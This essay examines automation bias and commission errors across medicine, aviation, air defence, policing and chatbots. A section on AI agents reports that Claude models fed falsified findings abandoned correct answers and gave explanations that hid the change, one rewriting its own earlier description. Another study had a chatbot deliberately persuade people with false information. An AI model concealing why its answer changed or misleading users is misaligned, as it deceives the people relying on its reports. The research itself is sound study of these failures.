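Mammogram readers may even be more skeptical of a machine than of a person. In many screening programs, two people read each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compares second readings made after an AI's first reading with those made after a human's. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had made the error. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI, at 80.8 percent compared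 with 85.0 percent, because the AI raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers had set. However, second readers are there to catch mistakes, so they may judge a first reading more critically than a doctor judges a suggestion meant to help.

### What experience does

Experienced clinicians are generally harder to mislead, but the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. This is a rough estimate because there were only five of them. When the suggested category was too high, the inexperienced group scored 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced group and 1.2 for the very experienced group. In the simulation with risk estimates, wrong advice reduced the accuracy of residents early in their training, while the accuracy of advanced residents remained steady.

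Among the pathologists, reliance scores were about 0.06 lower with each step up in experience (from under five years to five to ten, and so on), a total difference of 0.18 between the least and most experienced groups. In Goddard's study, less experienced family doctors changed their answers more often but did not have a significantly higher rate of negative consultations. There were only about 27 negative consultations to analyze, so the study could easily have missed a difference.

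Beginners may change their minds more because they know less, and this is often reasonable. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, on finding collapsed lungs in chest images, points out that junior doctors gain the most from correct AI output and are also the most likely to be misled by wrong output. Experienced doctors who resist bad advice may also resist good advice.

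The link between confidence and reliance is harder to interpret. Pathologists who felt surer of their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the AI, but greater confidence when they had the AI's help went with more reliance. Seeing the AI's number may have reassured them and led them to rely on it more, or they may have felt confident because they had agreed with it.

### What time pressure does

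The evidence that time pressure makes negative consultations more common is weak. In the pathology study, 19 of 280 estimates were negative consultations with the countdown, and 19 of 280 without it. The errors were larger under pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points from the truth compared with 19.4, which Rosbach and colleagues interpreted as more severe bias. With so few cases and such varied errors, chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

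They also found that under time pressure the AI's weight in the final estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the reliance score rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant increase. The higher score fits the idea that people rely more on a machine when they have less time to think, but the countdown also made the experts' unaided estimates less accurate. A less accurate first estimate is worse at predicting what the same expert will say two weeks later, so the final estimate would tend to move away from it and toward the AI's estimate even if reliance had not changed.

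A countdown on a single image also doesn't closely resemble the pressure of a pathologist's working day, which comes from the number of cases waiting. The prescribing experiment tested interruptions and more complex cases, and found no clear effect from either. The students accepted false alerts in 69.2 percent of the simpler scenarios, 59.5 percent of those with an interruption and 64.2 percent of those with more medicines and patient information. The researchers suspected that the harder scenarios weren't hard enough, since students without alerts missed nearly half of the dangerous medicines even in the simple ones.

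### How far the experiments apply to daily practice

Sánchez gives three reasons not to use Dratsch's figures as an estimate for routine screening. The AI was simulated, it was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, and the readings did not affect any patients. The high error rate may not have inflated the figures, though, because radiologists might follow the AI's mistakes even more readily if they were rare.

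The kind of mistake a system makes may matter more than how many it makes. Researchers who choose the wrong suggestions can attach them to images that a radiologist would normally find easy. A real system is more likely to fail on images that are also hard for people, where the contrary evidence is weaker. Following wrong advice on those images would still harm the patient, but fewer of the mistakes would be commission errors.

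Sánchez thinks that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use. That is probably right for mammography, but the same review describes an alert used in hundreds of American hospitals to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, about 88 percent of its alerts were false. They didn't test how doctors responded, so we can learn little from this about how often anyone followed a false alert. Doctors who receive many false alerts have good reason to check before acting on one.

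An electrocardiogram machine records the heart's electrical activity and offers a diagnosis, which the doctor can check against the tracing. *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) summarizes a study of recordings that the computer had wrongly labeled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and in 10 percent the mistake led to unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots. The medical students accepted false alerts at a much higher rate, but these were real patients, and drugs that prevent clots can cause serious bleeding. It isn't clear from these figures whether the clinicians misread the tracing themselves, trusted the label over their own reading or didn't check the tracing at all.

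The largest body of data from routine screening is more reassuring. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom they correctly cleared, was 98.5 percent in both groups, so the trial gives no sign of a net increase in false recalls. The AI could still have caused some false recalls and prevented about as many others.

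## Do chatbots and AI agents bring about the same error?

People do follow wrong chatbot answers despite having contrary evidence. But many mistakes made with chatbots aren't commission errors, because the user had nothing to check the answer against. AI agents that use other software as tools can also abandon a correct answer for a false finding. How often this happens depends heavily on the model and on how it receives the finding.

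A cockpit warning is a few words long, concerns one system and appears near gauges that measure the same thing. A chatbot answers questions on almost any subject and explains its answers in fluent prose. There is usually no independent information beside the answer to check it against, so any contrary evidence has to come from elsewhere.

### What counts as contrary evidence in a chat

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells someone that two medicines are safe together. If they take both even though the leaflet in their hand warns against it, they have made a commission error. If they have no leaflet and know nothing about the medicines, they have followed a wrong cue without contrary evidence.

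A warning that the person could have found with a short web search is hard to classify as available or unavailable. If everything online counted as available, following nearly any wrong answer would be a commission error, and the term would be of little use. Jovchevski and colleagues' test helps because it depends on the person's role. A pharmacist's job includes looking up interactions, so a reference book counts as available even if the pharmacist never opens it. It probably doesn't count for a patient who has no reason to doubt the answer.

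One recent experiment seems to mix the two kinds of mistake. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* that, without AI advice, people answered "I don't know" 44 percent of the time and were right 27 percent of the time. With it, those figures fell to 3 and 9 percent. The full title of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) indicates that the advice was wrong and that the experiment rewarded accuracy.

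If both figures are shares of all answers, wrong answers rose from 29 to 88 percent. Of that 59-point rise, about 41 points replaced an "I don't know" and about 18 replaced a correct answer. Only those 18 points are good candidates for commission errors. People who would otherwise have said "I don't know" were unwise to sound sure, but they had little knowledge to weigh against the advice.

Unlike an alarm, a chatbot can also give users a reason to dismiss contrary evidence. A pilot who sees normal gauges has to come up with the idea that the fire damaged the sensors. A chatbot user who objects that the leaflet warns against the combination may be told, for example, that the warning applies only to high doses. This could make users more prone to information rejection bias. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, confident language worsens automation bias, but found no study that had tested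 this directly.

### Puzzles that contain their own check

Sometimes the question itself contains the evidence against a chatbot's answer. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the tempting answer is 10 cents. Anyone who gets "10 cents" from a chatbot can refute it by adding the prices, since the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

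Shaw and Nave used seven puzzles of this type in three experiments released in January 2026. Participants could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, 238 people had the assistant and 121 did not. People with the assistant opened it for a little over half of the puzzles. When they opened it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8 percent of the time. Accuracy was 45.8 percent without the assistant, 71.0 percent when it was set to be right, and 31.5 percent when it was set to be wrong.

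The 79.8 percent overstates the assistant's influence, because many people fall for the tempting answer on their own. A fairer measure is the 14-point drop in accuracy compared with people who had no assistant. If the assistant affected only the puzzles for which people opened it, accuracy on those puzzles fell by about 27 points. An assistant that was wrong about half the time still left people slightly more accurate on average, at about 51 percent, and more confident, at 77 percent compared with 65.

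Shaw and Nave call this behavior "cognitive surrender", which means adopting the AI's answer without evaluating it. They distinguish it from automation bias, which they associate with particular errors, and describe it as a broader dependence in which people stop deliberating. Their measurements can't show that people stopped deliberating, because participants didn't record an answer before opening the chat. Someone who had already settled on 10 cents and wanted confirmation would count as having surrendered, even though they had thought about the problem, if badly.

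A 30-second time limit hardly changed how often people followed ChatGPT's wrong answers (72.3 percent, compared with 74.6 without a limit). Paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback had a larger effect, raising the share of wrong answers they rejected from 20.0 to 42.3 percent. Accuracy on a puzzle without ChatGPT also rose, from 42.4 to 64.2 percent, so the money and feedback seem to have made people think harder in general.

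### Physicians with wrong advice from ChatGPT

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, which ran from June to August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual references. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

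Reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians who received error-free advice averaged 84.9 percent, and those who received flawed advice averaged 73.3 percent. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 percent with flawed advice, a difference of 18.3 points after adjustment.

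These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the loss on the other three was about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the leading diagnosis. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of participants in the two groups consulted it. The loss among physicians who read the flawed advice may therefore have been larger.

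These were commission errors only if the physicians could have spotted the mistakes. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the planted errors as subtle but clinically significant and states that they "should be identifiable by trained doctors". The researchers expected this, but the trial can't show how many physicians would have diagnosed those cases correctly on their own because, as in Dratsch's mammogram experiment, no group worked without advice.

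A 2026 trial gives some indirect support for that expectation. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw an accuracy rating and a colored warning light for each recommendation, and they scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. A warning light doesn't supply the right diagnosis, so at least some of the physicians could probably find it themselves once they had a reason to look.

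Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before forming their own judgement. Physicians deferred particularly strongly when a language model's explanation came first. Neither this research nor the Pakistani trial shows whether the doctors overlooked the contrary details in a case or read them and explained them away.

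### Talking people out of a correct answer

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) recorded what people believed before they got advice. In one experiment, 420 psychology students answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. An assistant then advised them on five of the questions. On the fifth, it always argued against the correct answer that the student had been most sure of. Students' confidence in these answers averaged 95 percent.

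Some students discussed each question with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for up to five minutes. Others saw only a one-line hint that named an answer. On the last question, 42 percent of those who talked with the chatbot switched to the wrong answer, compared with 17 percent of those who saw a hint. These students had a correct answer in mind, so blinding can't easily explain the switches.

This comes closer than earlier work to testing whether fluent argument makes the error more likely, but the conversation differed from the hint in several ways at once. It was longer and interactive, and it gave reasons. The researchers had also told GPT-4.5 to be as persuasive as possible, using false information if necessary, which is not why chatbots are normally wrong. People can be persuasive too. In another of the researchers' experiments, students accepted a human adviser's position 65 percent of the time and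 a language model's 83 percent of the time.

A confident correct answer is also weaker evidence that a student knew the answer than it seems. In the team's first two experiments, which used the same questions, students got 49 percent right, about what they would have scored by tossing a coin. They could be just as sure of wrong answers. Their confidence averaged 87 percent across the four earlier questions on which they received advice, including two they had got wrong.

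Whether a switch was unreasonable therefore depends on what the student had learned about the assistant. Half of the students found out the correct answer after each round.

| What happened in the first four rounds | Switched after a conversation | Switched after a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant always right, student saw the answers | 67% | 25% |
| Assistant always wrong, student saw the answers | 21% | 6% |
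| Assistant always right, student did not see the answers | 38% | 19% |
| Assistant always wrong, student did not see the answers | 48% | 16% |

Students in the top row had watched the assistant get all four questions right, while their own first answers were right on only two. It was therefore reasonable to side with it on the fifth, even though it was wrong. Students in the second row had seen it give four wrong answers in a row, so their switches are the clearest commission errors in the experiment. Out of roughly 50 students in each group, about ten switched after a conversation and three after a hint.

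Without feedback, students followed the assistant that had always been wrong at least as often as the one that had always been right. The ten-point gap between them could be due to chance. People using a chatbot at home or at work often get no feedback either, since they tend to ask about things they don't know and may never learn whether the answer was right.

Researchers planted the wrong answers in all these experiments, so newer models would not necessarily change the results much. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but its explanations for them might also be more convincing.

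The conclusions of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) date from February, before most of these results appeared. The report draws on existing research, with guidance from more than 100 experts. It explains automation bias in two ways, that users overlook signs of error or that they rate the system's judgement above their own. These explanations are only as strong as the studies the report reviews, and they are still hard to tell apart in chatbot experiments.

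### AI agents that receive false findings

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and can use other programs as tools. When a tool returns a false finding, the agent is in much the same position as the pilot who received the false fire message.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) tested four of Anthropic's Claude models in August 2026. Each model answered up to 20 yes-or-no questions about medical images from the image alone, then received a false finding and answered again. The finding was either the output of an image-analysis tool that the model had to call itself or a sentence that the researchers attributed to a radiologist. The researchers counted a commission error only if the model's first answer had been correct.

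| Model | Accuracy from the image alone | Correct answers given up after the tool's finding | Correct answers given up after the radiologist's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.0% | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.4% | 6 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.0% | 3 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 72.2% | 1 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

With the tool, the higher-tier models gave up far fewer correct answers. Better image reading doesn't explain this, since their accuracy from the image alone was, if anything, lower. Part of Sonnet 5's apparent resistance came from not seeing the false finding at all. It called the tool in only eight of its 15 cases, and its error rate in those eight was 37.5 percent. Opus 5 gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool's finding was true or false, and a model that mostly ignores its tool avoids being misled by it but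 also gains little when the finding is true.

The claim attributed to a radiologist overturned most correct answers in every model. The models may have deferred to human expertise, or they may have responded to the different forms of the two findings. One was structured data that the model had requested, and the other was ordinary text in the conversation, which a model may treat as an assertion by the user. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate these explanations, and describe their study as a small pilot.

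The models almost never disclosed the change in their explanations. Roy and colleagues grouped the errors by model and by how the model received the false finding. In 10 of the 11 groups, none of the explanations mentioned a conflict with the finding, and in the other group two of 13 did. Most explanations cited the image as the basis for the new, wrong answer. In one case, Opus 5 first described a normally curved diaphragm with "no flattening". After the radiologist's claim, it reported that the normal curve was gone.

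The researchers asked for only a one-sentence explanation, which left little room to discuss a disagreement, and another language model did the labeling. Even so, the diaphragm example contradicts the model's own earlier description.

*Trusting the Tool*, a larger study from October 2026, gave language models notes from a program that analyzes code. It tested 11 model configurations from four vendors, including DeepSeek's deepseek-chat, on 916 pairs of functions, each with a vulnerable version and a repaired one. Some notes falsely stated that a missing safety check was present, and others falsely warned that an existing check was missing.

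The false assurances lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by 11 percentage points for deepseek-chat and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven other models. The false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and the models disputed them far more often than the false assurances. A model that accepts a false assurance is like the driver whose car computer finds nothing wrong, since both act on an explicit all-clear.

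The asymmetry may arise because a model can refute a false alarm by finding the check in the code, but to refute a false assurance it must establish that no such check exists anywhere in the function. The pilots who saw the false fire message had a similar difficulty, because they had to notice that signs of a fire were missing.

At least one model's accuracy with false assurances rose by 12 points when the researchers had it verify each note separately and then showed it the notes it had refuted. The evidence had been in its input from the start, and the model could use it when checking it was a separate task.

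### Where the parallel with people stops

The agents' behavior fits the definition of a commission error well. In one respect the evidence is cleaner than it is for people, because Roy and colleagues could present different findings to a model after exactly the same first answer, which nobody can do with a pilot or a doctor.

People may follow a wrong cue because they skip a check to save effort, leave responsibility to the machine, or want to avoid blame. None of these tests shows a similar cause in a model. Blinding is also harder to define for a model, because the image or code is part of its input throughout, whereas an operator can leave a gauge unopened. The altered description of the diaphragm resembles the pilots' phantom memories of a fire, but the model could have either read the image differently or written a sentence to fit its new answer.

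A radiologist who reviews only the agent's final output can also adopt its error, because that output gives a confident answer with reasons that appear to come from the image. The best evidence against the answer may be the agent's own first description, which the radiologist will see only if the system saves and displays it.

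## What do accidents and wrongful decisions outside the laboratory show?

Outside the laboratory, people have followed wrong automated cues against contrary evidence, with serious results. But several of the best-known examples don't clearly meet all four conditions for a commission error, usually because the operator had little evidence or almost no time to weigh it. The clearest cases are arrests in which police had hours or months to check a face-recognition match.

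### A false stall warning at takeoff

On July 30, 1992, a Trans World Airlines (TWA) jet with 292 people on board took off from John F. Kennedy airport in New York. As it left the runway, the first officer's control column began to shake, a warning that the wings are close to stalling. A faulty sensor had triggered it. *Aborted Takeoff Shortly After Liftoff* (1993), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, concludes that the airplane was performing normally and could have climbed away.

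The airspeed was the best evidence against the warning. The captain had just called out two of the takeoff speeds, and the airplane was flying about 14 knots faster than the target speed for its initial climb. The first officer, who was flying, announced a stall and abruptly handed control to the captain about 15 feet above the ground. The captain decided to land on the remaining runway. The airplane hit the runway two to three seconds after the handover, descending at 14 feet per second, more than twice the design limit. The impact broke part of the right wing, and fire destroyed the airplane. Everyone escaped, but ten people were injured.

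The captain told investigators that the airplane had the proper speed and attitude but was not flying. This sounds like information rejection bias, since he reported the contrary evidence correctly and believed the warning anyway. But the crew had also felt the airplane sink, which seemed to confirm the warning. The NTSB thinks the first officer most likely caused the sinking when he reacted to the false warning by pushing the control column forward or letting it move forward.

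The investigators wrote that the pilots should have recognized the warning as false from the speed and the flap settings. Several other crews had received false stall warnings at liftoff and flown on safely, including one in the same airplane less than a month earlier. So the time condition seems to hold for the first officer, whose airplane was climbing normally, but it is doubtful for the captain, who took over when the airplane was already descending.

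Landing would have been the wrong response even if the stall warning had been true, because the proper response is more engine power and a controlled change of pitch. The NTSB named three probable causes: the design of the warning system, TWA's failure to fix a sensor that had malfunctioned nine times before, and poor coordination between the pilots. TWA hadn't trained its crews to deal with false warnings just after takeoff.

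### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

The Patriot is a US Army air-defense system that classifies objects on its radar and can fire missiles at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly jets, killing three people. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) treats these shootings as an example of automation bias built into an organization, because the Army had taught its operators to react quickly and trust the system. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an account in which the operators followed the system's classification even though they had noticed some displays were wrong.

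The British inquiry into the first shooting, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), describes a crew that had much less information. A Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew's radar displayed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for them. The crew sent the coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

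The Tornado's transponder, the device that should have replied, had a fault that the aircraft's crew didn't know about. The Patriot unit also lacked the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighboring unit. The inquiry thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have helped the Patriot crew, but they had no access to one. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting would also have let an apparent missile come closer.

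The failed radio check added little verification, because the Patriot's computer already used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria for identifying a missile. If the crew took the silence as separate confirmation, they counted the same evidence twice.

The British board listed the overly broad classification criteria, the rules for firing, the crew's training and the transponder fault among the contributing factors. American investigators found no negligence by the crew, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Based on these findings, the shooting barely meets the second condition, that contrary evidence was available, even though it is a standard example of automation bias.

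The second shooting, of a Navy F/A-18 on April 2, is harder to call a commission error because the officer in charge apparently did not mean to fire. The account comes from *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the 1970s. After the Tornado's loss, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. Radar interference then produced a false missile track, and the officer ordered the launchers to "ready". The firing units were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired by itself. Its missile hit the jet while searching for the nonexistent target.

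According to Central Command's summary, as reported in a 2004 news story in the AI Incident Database, the Patriot unit instead mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, and a command center made the same mistake. Either way, the officer followed a wrong cue only as far as preparing to fire. An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for not stopping the missile after launch, when there was, in the board's view, enough evidence to do so. That would be a failure to intervene in the machine's action rather than a case of acting on its advice.

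### Arrests after a wrong face match

On September 17, 2023, face-recognition software at a casino in Reno, Nevada, reported that Jason Killinger was a "100% match" for a man the casino had banned for sleeping on the premises. Killinger, a UPS truck driver, says he tried to show the police officer several forms of identification, a UPS pay stub and a vehicle registration in his name, and that he was accused of getting a fake driver's license through a friend at the licensing office. The police held him for about half a day, until his fingerprints proved who he was. Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability over Mistake AI Based* quotes the officer's body camera recording.

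The recording is unusual because it captures the officer's reasoning during the arrest. The officer mentioned that Killinger might have a "doppelgänger", but concluded that the two men were the same person with "two different IDs with two different names". The officer knew about the contrary evidence and reinterpreted it to fit the match. There was no emergency, and the fingerprint check that settled the question could have been done sooner.

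This case comes closest to meeting all four conditions. One license can be forged, but a license, a pay stub and a registration that agree are much harder to dismiss. The officer also relied on the strong resemblance between the photographs, but this was weak evidence. Face-recognition software selects people who look alike, so a wrong match will often convince a human observer too.

The same problem affects photo lineups. The ACLU of Florida's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* describes the arrest of Robert Dillon in August 2024 for allegedly trying to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. A program had flagged Dillon as a "possible match" for grainy surveillance photos, and a restaurant employee then picked his photo from a lineup. A witness's choice may not confirm the match, because the software finds people who resemble the culprit and the witness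 may pick a stranger for that resemblance alone.

Police had eight months to check Dillon's denial before they arrested him. An investigator telephoned him in December 2023, and he immediately denied any involvement, according to *AI Facial Recognition Technology Under Scrutiny in Florida Lawsuit*. Dillon sued in June 2026. According to ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach*, the police allegedly left several facts out of their application for an arrest warrant, including that the suspect was a regular at the restaurant, that Dillon lived five hours away and had told police he had never been to the city, and that a search of license-plate records had found no trace of his car nearby.

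These are one side's claims in a lawsuit. If they are true, the police had the contrary evidence and set it aside, so blinding can't explain the arrest. The claims don't establish whether the police honestly discounted that evidence or withheld it to get the warrant. Withholding it would be misconduct rather than bias. The judge who approved the warrant would have had little contrary evidence to consider.

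Blinding better describes a case in ACLU of Georgia's *More Than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests*. Police in Maryland suspected Ms. Williams, a woman from Oklahoma, after someone on an email list ran a suspect's picture through face-recognition software. The detectives never checked whether Williams could have been in Maryland, although location-tagged social media posts placed her in Oklahoma. A bank investigator told police in one county that the match came from software, but told police in two others only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams. Detectives in those two counties may not have known that the identification came from software.

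Courts have only begun to decide who is responsible. In March 2026 a federal judge ruled that qualified immunity, which often protects US officials from personal lawsuits, covered the Reno officer for the arrest. The judge allowed Killinger to add the city as a defendant, and other claims against the officer continue. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports the officer's testimony that the department usually accepted matches from reputable businesses. After a training session on face recognition, the officer admitted that he would not make the same decision again. This suggests that a mistaken belief about the software's reliability was at least part of the cause.

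### When an organization relies on the machine

The British Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, wrongly showed money missing from branches. Kahn and colleagues write that this led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who ran the branches. Accepting Horizon's figures meant believing that hundreds of sub-postmasters had turned to theft and fraud. Kahn and colleagues call it a notable case of automation bias, because users accepted the system's errors despite substantial evidence to the contrary.

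The number of sub-postmasters accused was itself contrary evidence. Someone handling a single prosecution might have found it quite plausible that one sub-postmaster was dishonest, but managers who knew about hundreds of similar cases had far more reason to suspect the software. They also had plenty of time to investigate it.

The managers' motives are uncertain. An organization that has already accused many people has reasons to defend its computer, whatever its managers privately believe. Kahn and colleagues also quote a researcher who blames "the gross failure of management" rather than technology. If managers doubted the accounts and prosecuted anyway, they weren't misled by a cue, and automation bias doesn't explain their decisions. Establishing what they believed would require internal records and testimony.

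The dispute over Lavender, the Israeli targeting system, is also about what organizations ask of their staff. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Downey (2025) described its use as automation bias, and Abraham (2024) reported approvals within a few seconds. Jovchevski and colleagues reject the label "automation bias" to the extent that analysts had no reasonable chance to verify a target or act on what they found.

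The label "automation bias" may still fit, because Kahn and colleagues define it as a tendency to rely too much on an automated system, regardless of how much time the person has. By that definition, approving a target after a few seconds is excessive reliance, whoever set the pace. The people who set the pace may also have been biased, if they thought the lists were so accurate that a few seconds of review was enough.

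The narrower definition is better for judging an individual analyst, because it is unfair to accuse someone of ignoring evidence they had no time to consult. It is less useful for judging the command. To decide whether the analysts made commission errors in this narrower sense, we would need to know whether they could have taken longer without penalty and whether the files in front of them contained anything that pointed to a mistake.

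### Why case reports can't give a rate

Investigators already know the outcome when they judge a decision, which can bias their judgment. Hawley calls the Army board's proposed reprimand "an obvious example of hindsight bias" and doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18. The criticism of the TWA pilots is better supported because other crews had handled the same false warning correctly, a comparison that few inquiries can make.

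Cases also come to light because something went wrong. There is usually no inquiry when a crew obeys a true warning, or obeys a false one without harm. The record of arrests is similarly incomplete. Biometric Update counted Killinger's as at least the twelfth false arrest in the United States from improper use of face recognition, but that count leaves out wrongly accused people who never went public. There is also no comparable count of correct matches, or of false matches that detectives checked and dropped, so the arrests don't show what share of investigations were careless.

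The missing numbers matter because a system can classify almost every aircraft correctly and still be wrong in a substantial share of its alerts. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Department, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine Patriot engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during the 30 days of the war. If the Patriot had mistaken just one in 10,000 of those flights for a missile, it would have produced about four false missile tracks in addition to the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile tracks would have been false.

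The Patriot's overall record offers little guidance on how far to trust the symbol for an anti-radiation missile that the Tornado triggered. Patriot units fired on nine real missiles and two friendly jets, so they were right nine times out of 11, but all nine missiles were ballistic.

Collecting only cases in which a machine was wrong also leaves out cases in which people misread correct information from a machine. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues report that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, while the crew reported a descending military one. The crew was fighting Iranian ships at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack. So people under stress can misread a display to fit what they expect, even when no machine has suggested the wrong answer.

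Even a thorough inquiry rarely establishes what people noticed. The TWA jet's recorders captured speech and the airplane's movement, but not where the pilots looked. The microphone did not pick up the shaking of the control column, so investigators inferred it from other evidence. The captain commented on the airspeed only after the accident, which can't show whether the captain had considered it during those two or three seconds. The Defense Science Board wrote that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of the Patriot incidents. Laboratory researchers can stop a simulation and question the operator, so they are better able to separate blinding from information rejection bias.

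### Is the person who followed the machine to blame?

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two faults in people who follow a wrong automated cue. Someone who doesn't check the cue is negligent, because they should have known better given the information available and the duties of their role. Someone who knows the contrary evidence and still defers is at fault for giving up a duty to judge.

The three researchers argue that people are kept involved in life-and-death decisions because someone should weigh the facts about the particular person affected and be able to justify the decision by them. An operator who sees evidence against the machine but defers to it can say only that the system has usually been right, which is not a fact about the person who was harmed. That operator has not done the job they were there to do. The researchers consider such an error morally more troubling than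 the same error by a machine that had openly been given the decision.

The charge of negligence fits the Maryland detectives, if the account of their investigation is accurate. They had time to check the alibi, which is ordinary police work, and an innocent person's liberty was at stake. The charge doesn't fit the soldiers who shot down the Tornado, because they did what the Army had trained them to do with the little information they had. It is also hard to apply to people who look at the evidence without taking it in. The students in the spacecraft simulation who opened every reading and still missed the contradiction had made the effort that a duty to check seems to require.

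A duty must also be one that people can meet. Hawley recounts a general's question about how to keep Patriot crews alert through 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Hawley thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He described the dangers for air defense in an unpublished 1992 paper, but the Army still reduced its crews' experience and training after the 1991 Gulf War. The people who designed the job therefore deserve more of the blame than whoever was on duty when it went wrong.

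The duty to judge is harder to assess, because a machine's past accuracy is also evidence about the case at hand and can be a good reason to follow it. Doctors rely on a laboratory test's past accuracy in this way, and nobody accuses them of giving up their judgement.

Still, the three researchers have a strong reply. If the machine's average reliability were reason enough to follow it, no human reviewer would be needed. A reviewer adds something only by noticing when a case may be an exception, so citing the average after noticing one is not enough. This supports a duty to ask whether the contrary evidence makes the present case different, though the reviewer may conclude that it doesn't. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that an operator may follow the system, provided the operator has reflected on the decision and takes responsibility for it.

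They also argue that deference can undermine the operator's autonomy. Suppose software labels a lung nodule benign, but a radiologist sees irregular edges, knows that the patient smoked heavily, and concludes that the nodule probably isn't benign. If the radiologist still discharges the patient because the software seems more authoritative, the action conflicts with the radiologist's own belief. They concede that this argument fails when the radiologist is unsure and reasonably trusts the software more. In those cases, they look for a pattern of continued deference after repeated errors. Someone who keeps yielding to the system without trusting it any less may no longer be revising their beliefs in response to evidence. That is plausible, but we can't identify such a pattern from one accident or arrest.

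The account does not fully explain the Reno arrest. The officer looked at the photographs, considered a lookalike and gave reasons for rejecting the documents, so he was exercising judgement, though badly, rather than simply deferring. People who explain away contrary evidence may sincerely feel they have weighed it, so telling them they have a duty to judge would change little.

It is also debatable whether an error is worse when a human reviewer defers to the machine than when the machine openly decides alone. It may be worse because a reviewer's presence can lead others to assume that someone has checked. But the person harmed is no better off if the machine acted alone, and a reviewer who sometimes defers may still catch other errors.

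An individual can still be at fault when the organization is also to blame. If Reno's police department usually accepted matches from casinos, that helps explain why the officer trusted this one, but it is a much weaker excuse for dismissing the documents that contradicted the match.

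## When is it reasonable to follow the machine, and how common is the opposite mistake?

Following a machine against contrary evidence is reasonable when the machine is more likely to be right than the evidence, after allowing for the harm each mistake would do. By this standard, some of the errors in the experiments were reasonable, but not those of people who knew their gauges were always accurate. People also reject correct advice, and in some studies they do so more often than they accept wrong advice.

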